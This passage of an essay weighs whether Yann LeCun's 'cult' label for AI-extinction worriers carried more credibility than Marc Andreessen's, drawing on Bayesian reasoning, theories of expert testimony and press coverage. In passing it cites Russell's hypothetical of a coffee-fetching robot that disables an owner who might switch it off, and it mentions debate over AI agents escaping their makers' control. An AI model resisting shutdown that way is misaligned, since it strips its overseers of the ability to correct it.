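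LeCun used the word "cult" again on 22 November 2026, about a year after announcing that he would leave Meta. He was replying on X to a video of Amodei telling the Senate that a developer can't control a model once it has released the weights. In the comments he called the people around Amodei a messianic cult, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026) identifies the target as the effective altruism movement, which LeCun said "basically owns Anthropic" and "wants to save humanity from itself". LeCun no longer had an employer to please, and he used stronger religious language about a named movement than in most of what he wrote at Meta.

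He also claimed that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research leader, held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The fear looks overblown now. 观察者网 describes a test by Cornell researchers in which the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. But OpenAI released the full model that November, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make such releases illegal.

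Two other details suggest that LeCun believes what he says about openness. Meta became more secretive, and talk of restricting what its researchers could publish was one of his reasons for leaving, as French Tech Journal recounts. He kept arguing for open models after Meta had lost much of its enthusiasm for them. In June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, he attacked the ban as medieval (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*), even though it hurt a company he despises.

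The test is strong evidence against the idea that Meta dictated LeCun's opinion, but much weaker evidence about whether twelve years there helped to form it. It involves one man, and people rarely give up a position they have defended in public for years, whoever first encouraged them to take it.

LeCun also exchanged his interest in Meta for one in his own startup, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That was well above the €500 million target Smith had described. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology company Nabla, is chief executive. In a statement quoted by Singapore EDB, the company said its systems would predict how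 situations evolve and plan actions "with an emphasis on safety and reliability".

Investors have little reason to back LeCun's startup if LLMs are about to surpass people at everything. When the head of an LLM company warns that its next model might be dangerously intelligent, he is also implying that the startup has taken the wrong approach. LeCun therefore gains if people think such warnings are deluded. He also gains if investors lose faith in LLM companies. In June 2026 he warned that these companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

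This interest doesn't explain all his opinions, however. A company that advertises safe AI would benefit if customers feared the alternative, so claiming "zero concerns" about AI agents escaping their makers' control seems a poor way to promote one. He was also calling LLMs a dead end years before he had a startup to promote.

### The other side's interests

Hinton does well on the same test. He gave up a senior post at Google to speak freely, although at 75 he was giving up less than a younger scientist would have. His reason for leaving also counts against LeCun, because it implies that a senior scientist at a technology company considers the company's interests when he speaks. LeCun may never have noticed such pressure, since what he wanted to say suited Meta.

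Bengio runs LawZero, which depends on governments and donors who think AI is dangerous. It would struggle to raise money if everyone decided that AI wasn't dangerous. But he changed his mind about the danger roughly two years before he founded LawZero, so the need for funding can't explain why he did.

The company chiefs are harder to judge, because they have reasons both to stress the danger of AI and to play it down. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports LeCun saying that chief executives have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was talking about forecasts of job losses, but the same reasoning applies to extinction warnings, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Yet he told Forlini that Amodei and Altman's talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two remarks are compatible only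 if the warnings win over investors or regulators while frightening the public.

The warnings may not even win over regulators. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* analysis in which five of every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the rate for OpenAI and Altman. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring about the ban on foreign access to its models. If the critics are right, the warnings lost Anthropic customers, which makes them look more sincere, though a cynical strategy can also backfire.

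Effective altruists also have money at stake, but not in the way LeCun suggests. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Someone with a financial stake in those companies has a reason to play down the danger, or at least to oppose anything that would halt their business.

### What a motive can show

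A motive makes testimony less informative. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction is negligible and that it is serious, and then hears an expert call it negligible. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{negligible}\mid\text{says so})}{P(\text{serious}\mid\text{says so})} = \frac{P(\text{says so}\mid\text{negligible})}{P(\text{says so}\mid\text{serious})}\times\frac{P(\text{negligible})}{P(\text{serious})}.$$

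The last fraction is 1 here, so everything depends on how much more likely the expert is to say this when it is true. With invented figures for three experts:

| Expert | Says "negligible" if it is | Says "negligible" if it isn't | Reader's new confidence that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the answer | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Job colours the answer | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Would say it regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |

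The biased expert's claim that the risk is negligible is weak evidence, and the mouthpiece's is no evidence at all. Neither claim is a reason to think the risk is serious. For that, an expert would have to be more likely to call the risk negligible when it is serious than when it isn't, and a salary from Meta doesn't have that effect. A critic who rejects LeCun's conclusion because Meta paid him makes the same mistake as someone who rejects a warning because it comes from a cult.

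Readers can also check an argument without trusting the person who makes it, unlike testimony. LeCun's formula for LLM errors fails because models can correct their mistakes, and it would still fail if he had only ever worked at New York University.

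## Was the label more credible from scientists than from investors?

Few people have the time or training to check an argument about neural networks, so most judge it partly by who is making it. In 2023, a billionaire investor and a Turing laureate both called fear of AI a cult.

### The investor's version

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that first made the web popular, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, a week after the *Statement on AI Risk*, the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

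The essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last, and thinks existing laws and defensive AI can deal with it. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI.

Andreessen explains the alarm with an idea borrowed, as Kahn noted, from Bruce Yandle, who studied the history of regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks that most reform movements contain both sorts of people and that the bootleggers usually get what they want. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its supporters wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

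In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are those who stand to profit from regulation. Andreessen says it isn't enough to impugn their motives, and that he will consider their arguments on the merits. But he then finds the believers so extreme that he questions their motives. He suggests that some of the people building AI warn about it because that makes their work sound important, and that others earn a living as safety experts. He also says that "AI risk" has become a cult.

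He introduces the cult by listing notorious Californian ones, including the Manson Family, Heaven's Gate and the Peoples Temple, which lost more than 900 members in a mass murder-suicide in 1978. He then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts details about AI in square brackets. He gives AI bans and airstrikes on data centres as examples of the dramatic events that will change the world, and he adds to the believers' promised reward in a purified world that people will at least acknowledge they were right all along.

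That last insertion is a poor match, since almost anyone who argues for a position hopes to be proved right. The method would also work on Andreessen's essay, in which he expects AI to transform society, calls its development a "moral obligation" and describes a possible "material utopia". Yudkowsky proposed the airstrikes, writing in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban. Most people who signed the *Statement on AI Risk* had not proposed anything similar.

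### Where LeCun's version differs

Andreessen and LeCun both opposed licensing for large AI models, and both suspected the companies that supported it of trying to get rid of competitors. But they gave incompatible reasons for believing that AI won't kill everyone. Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". LeCun wants to build machines that have goals, expects them to become smarter than people, and relies on guardrails to keep them safe.

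Andreessen's argument is also weaker than LeCun's. Andreessen says AI won't want to kill us because it isn't alive. But the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example isn't alive either, and disabling an owner who might switch it off would still help it fetch the coffee. LeCun has answered Russell's argument, though his answer leaves problems unsolved.

| | Andreessen | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A "millenarian apocalypse cult" | "Apocalyptic cults" |
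| Who belongs | Fringe figures, wealthy donors and some industry experts | Activists and their donors, and later effective altruists |
| Why AI won't kill everyone | It is not alive and has no goals | Engineers will give it safe goals |
| Evidence of a cult | A definition from Wikipedia | Activists' messages about their despair |
| Policy aim | Build AI as fast as possible and beat China | Keep AI research and open models free of licensing |

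Andreessen also applied his label to more people. He wrote that some of the "true believers" were "actual innovators of the technology", which in June 2023 was a fair description of Hinton and Bengio, although he named neither. LeCun, who knew both men well, only ever said they were wrong. He therefore never lent his scientific standing to Andreessen's most insulting claim, that some of the inventors of modern AI had become zealots.

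Nobody can say which of the two used the word "cult" first, because LeCun's earliest known use has no exact date. Either man could have borrowed it from the other, or both could have heard it from other people in the industry.

### The letter to President Biden

The investor and the scientist both signed one document, a letter objecting to President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and it included plans for the government to develop testing guidelines for AI models. Press Herald reported the following week that Andreessen's firm had sent Biden the letter. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that having to report to the government would make new tools harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could hurt open-source developers.

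LeCun signed that letter, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral about LeCun, but the copy a16z posted on X also has LeCun's signature, along with those of Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz.

The letter contained a false statement about LeCun's own field. Researchers call neural networks "black boxes" because they can read every number inside one without knowing what most of the numbers do. The letter said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of models, wrote that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was untrue. The programmer John Carmack,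 another signatory, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. Casado, who had made the same claim to a Senate forum, conceded the point when pressed.

It is not clear whether LeCun had read the passage. That July he had told an MIT audience that LLMs were "not controllable", which is hard to reconcile with a letter presenting their inner workings as a solved problem. An official who saw his signature could reasonably have assumed that a Turing laureate had checked what the letter said about neural networks. This is the clearest case in which LeCun's standing made the investors' argument look stronger than it was. However, the letter was about regulation and openness, and he could have signed it without thinking of anyone as a cultist.

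### What an AI scientist is an expert in

Someone who calls people worried about extinction a cult claims that the risk is low, that these people behave like cult members, and that others should oppose them. Expertise in machine learning helps a lot in judging the claim about risk. LeCun understands how neural networks learn, what they fail at and how engineers fix them. Andreessen knows about software and companies but has not done research on neural networks.

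Whether a group behaves like a cult is a question for psychologists and scholars of religion, so LeCun had no more authority on it than Andreessen. He had read some distressing chat messages, but anyone else could have read them.

Both men were trespassing, in the sense the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes in *Epistemic Trespassing*. They were competent in one field and passed judgment in another where they weren't. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. In later life Pauling promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. His prizes made people listen, but they weren't evidence that the treatment worked, and clinical trials failed to support it.

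According to Watson (2022), which develops the idea, Ballantyne argues that trespassing is usually, but not always, a bad way to form beliefs. A trespasser can study the new field or work with people who know it. The idea also applies to Hinton and Bengio, since estimating the chance of extinction takes more than knowledge of neural networks. But LeCun went further outside his own field than they did when he diagnosed a cult.

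The claim that people should oppose the worriers is political and depends partly on facts about funding. Andreessen and LeCun both complained about wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on AI's existential risks to a few donors close to effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was more fragmented than that. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

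Weiss-Blatt's figures support LeCun's complaint about influence much better than anything he wrote himself, and finding them didn't require expertise in computer science. But they don't show how large the danger is, as Adelstein says. Medical charities also depend on rich donors, and the diseases they fight are still real.

### Should his standing have counted?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposes that a layperson choose between experts who disagree by looking at the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, the rivals' credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

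Laypeople often can't judge the arguments directly, but Goldman points out that they can notice who answers objections and who ignores them. LeCun argued with Russell at length, so he does better on this test than Andreessen, but not clearly better than Bengio, who published replies to 22 objections.

Credentials also favour LeCun over Andreessen, but not over Hinton or Bengio. Suppose a layperson starts out undecided between "negligible" and "serious", and thinks each laureate has an 80 percent chance of being right. If she hears only LeCun, she should become 80 percent confident that the risk is negligible. When she learns that Hinton disagrees, the two opinions cancel out, returning her to 50 percent. If Bengio independently reaches the same view as Hinton, her confidence that the risk is negligible falls to 20 percent.

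Bengio's opinion would count for less if he had simply copied it from Hinton. Goldman expresses the extra weight of a second expert, B, who agrees with a first expert, A, as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(B\text{ agrees}\mid A\text{ says so, and it is true})}{P(B\text{ agrees}\mid A\text{ says so, and it is false})}.$$

If B repeats whatever A says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and B's statement adds no evidence. If Bengio would copy Hinton half the time and think independently the other half, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The layperson would be 40 percent confident that the risk is negligible, rather than 20 percent.

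Goldman's own example of people whose agreement adds no evidence is a guru with slavish followers. The cult label could matter for the same reason. If thousands of people feared extinction only because Yudkowsky told them to, their numbers would be no reason to believe him, and pointing this out would be a public service. But the label would have to be true of the people whose opinions carry weight. Hinton and Bengio say the speed of AI progress changed their minds, and LeCun has never suggested that they were following a guru.

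Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's rule about followers isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can differ in how well they choose whom to follow. If a patient consulted six doctors before choosing one, her choice gives her friends useful evidence about that doctor, even if she now believes everything he says. By the same reasoning, a volunteer's agreement with Yudkowsky would add a little support for his view if the volunteer had read both sides before deciding to trust him.

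If financial interests make a person less credible, they count against both Andreessen and LeCun. Andreessen wrote that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", and that readers should treat such people's statements accordingly. In the same essay he says his firm is thrilled to back as many AI engineers as it can. Readers who discount a safety researcher's claims because of her grant should also discount an investor's because of his portfolio. LeCun had a salary from Meta and later a stake in his own startup.

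Andreessen's firm invested early in Facebook, Slack and Lyft, which suggests skill at picking companies. LeCun's success is far more relevant, because he was right about neural networks for decades while most of his field doubted them. But his more recent forecast that developers would abandon LLMs was wrong, and that forecast bears more directly on how dangerous the next systems will be.

So LeCun's standing should have mattered to someone who had heard only from him and Andreessen. It should have mattered little once that person heard about Hinton and Bengio, whose names were at the top of a widely reported statement before either LeCun or Andreessen is known to have used the word "cult".

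*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a layperson in doubt can't reliably reach a better-justified opinion by rating the reliability of rival experts. That seems right about the three laureates, whose credentials are nearly identical. But Goldman's tests still help rule out weaker sources, and Andreessen does badly on most of them.

### What is known about trust

When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 14,500 American adults in late 2021, 77 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, and 40 percent had that much confidence in business leaders. If people thought of LeCun as a scientist, he started with a large advantage over Andreessen. But LeCun was also an executive at one of the largest technology companies in the world, and the survey doesn't show whether people saw him as a scientist or an executive.

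Psychologists have studied the effect of a speaker's reputation since at least 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles on four subjects and changed only the named source. For example, they attributed an article about atomic submarines to Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across the four subjects, a net 23 percent of students moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with about 7 percent when it wasn't.

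Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students apparently remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with who had written it. If the cult label works the same way, LeCun's reputation would have added most to its credibility on the day he used it, and a month later people might remember only that somebody had called AI safety a cult.

A speaker's credibility depends on motives as well as reputation. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, which was against his interests, but not when he argued for giving them less. Andreessen and LeCun both wanted what suited their firms. An audience that knew this would probably have trusted both of them less, and LeCun's advantage as a scientist would have shrunk. Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely,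 was more like the criminal arguing against his own interests.

There is less evidence about AI in particular. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts strongly influence how the public sees AI's risks, especially existential risk, which people know about more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. If so, an expert who calls the danger imaginary might have unusual influence too. But the same paper notes that most people worry more about losing their jobs than about extinction, so many may never have cared who was right about extinction.

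Existing studies of messages about AI risk haven't isolated the effect of who the speaker is. In Field's experiment, a text by Stuart Russell barely changed AI experts' opinions, but every participant who read it knew or could find out that he was an expert, and none read the same text under an investor's name. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares attendees' views before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. With one event and one audience, nobody can tell how much of any change was due to the speakers' standing. The Munk vote doesn't isolate the effect of LeCun's standing either, since he shared the stage with three other people.

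### How journalists treated the two men

Kahn's *Fortune* column of 14 June 2023 discussed Andreessen and LeCun together, as optimists fighting back against the "doom narrative" in the same week. He thought Andreessen's essay was worth reading but full of strawmen, and that Andreessen didn't engage seriously enough with counterarguments and worried far too little about the harm existing AI could do. He found it "bracing" to hear LeCun's views.

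The difference in tone is obvious, but Kahn objected to what Andreessen had written, not to his being an investor. He also didn't treat LeCun as a disinterested scientist. He wrote that it was "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer had committed itself to open source, and he mentioned that Hinton and Bengio disagreed. The column is also an imperfect comparison for the label itself, because its cult language comes from Andreessen's essay. Kahn quoted LeCun calling the danger "preposterous", with no mention of religion.

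Other coverage followed the same pattern. Shin's headline two weeks later called Andreessen a "VC billionaire". In October he published another manifesto, whose discussion of technology began "We are being lied to". Fortune (2023) contrasted him with Andrew Ng, who had also told people worried about AI that they were wrong but had first acknowledged their fears. Andreessen had accused others of belonging to a cult, but the article described his own optimism as leaving no room for doubt and "more like blind faith".

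The press usually called LeCun a "godfather of AI". A blog post about Biden's executive order from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, advised readers to heed a warning from "AI godfather Yann LeCun" about companies trying to control AI. The writer used LeCun's scientific standing to support a claim about lobbying, on which a prize for neural networks gives no special authority. Lincoln Daily News used the title more helpfully when LeCun signed an open letter against draft European AI rules in June 2023. It explained that the other two of the three "godfathers" had signed letters warning about AI, so readers could see that people with the same title disagreed.

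Journalists can't solve the problem by reporting what most experts think if the most prominent ones disagree. The Reuters Institute (2026) discusses how reporters should handle conflict and where the "consensus model" of science journalism fails. Kahn handled this by describing each man's argument and his employer's interest, which gave readers several of the things Goldman says they need.

Reporters didn't always rely on LeCun's name to make a story. Press Herald's article on the letter to Biden named the heads of Shopify, Replit and Mistral among the signatories but left LeCun out. Its scientific opinion came from Ng, who said he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct". These few articles suggest that reporters treated the scientists with more respect than the investors, but confirming this would require comparing a large random sample of articles.

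### Who had access to governments?

LeCun reached people in power. He told reporters in June 2023 that he had just advised the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on AI policy. Meta had not been invited to a White House meeting of leading AI companies, but LeCun said it was talking to the White House "through other channels". That September he gave evidence to the US Senate's intelligence committee. His written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), opens with his professorship at New York University, followed by his job at Meta. He also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

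LeCun had a low opinion of some of the other people governments were consulting. After a report that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had helped inspire Biden's executive order, LeCun posted that governments should "listen to people who know what they are talking about". Hinton and Bengio meet that standard as easily as he does.

Investors also got a hearing in Washington, though they had no scientific prizes. In February 2024 Ben Horowitz told Axios (2024) there that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Two months earlier, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI and doomsday scenarios, Casado (2023) titled his opening section "The Threat of AI Doomerism" and complained that people predicted the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". Investors repeated the accusation in later disputes. Fortune (2024)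 reported that Casado campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing that the governor vetoed in 2024. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

American policy moved in the direction LeCun and the investors wanted. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) describes a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", and counts China's rapid progress among the causes. Casado, Midha and Torenberg have an interest in how people tell this story, but China is a plausible explanation, and so is the change of president in January 2025. Either could have changed policy without anyone in government believing that the worriers were a cult, let alone believing it because a scientist said so.

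### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have compared how people respond to the same cult label from a scientist and from an investor. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would write two versions of a short passage dismissing extinction risk, identical except that one calls the worriers an apocalyptic cult and the other calls them mistaken. They would randomly attribute each version to either a prize-winning AI scientist at a technology company or a technology investor. Participants would then estimate the risk, rate how much the worriers resemble a cult, and say whether governments should listen to them. Asking these questions separately would show which of the label's three claims people had accepted.

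The plain version is essential, because people may believe a scientist more than an investor whatever either of them says. Here are some invented results, as average estimates of the risk of extinction:

| | "They are mistaken" | "They are a cult" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 12% | 9% |
| Investor | 14% | 13% |

People who read the cult version give an estimate 4 points lower when it comes from the scientist. But the scientist was already 2 points more persuasive without the label, so his standing made the label itself only 2 points more effective:

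$$(12-9)-(14-13)=2.$$

An effect this small takes many people to detect. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of σ points and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of δ points at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of the four groups needs about

$$n = 4\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. With σ = 20 and δ = 2, that is 3,136 per group, or about 12,500 in all. A study that left out the plain version could detect a 2-point difference between the speakers with a quarter as many participants, but it would mistake general trust in scientists for something special about the label.

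The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later, in case people remember the label but forget who used it, as Hovland and Weiss's students seem to have done. They should also tell half the participants that two scientists with the same prize consider the risk serious. If the label is much more persuasive from the scientist than from the investor only among participants who weren't told this, his advantage depends on people not knowing that his peers disagree.
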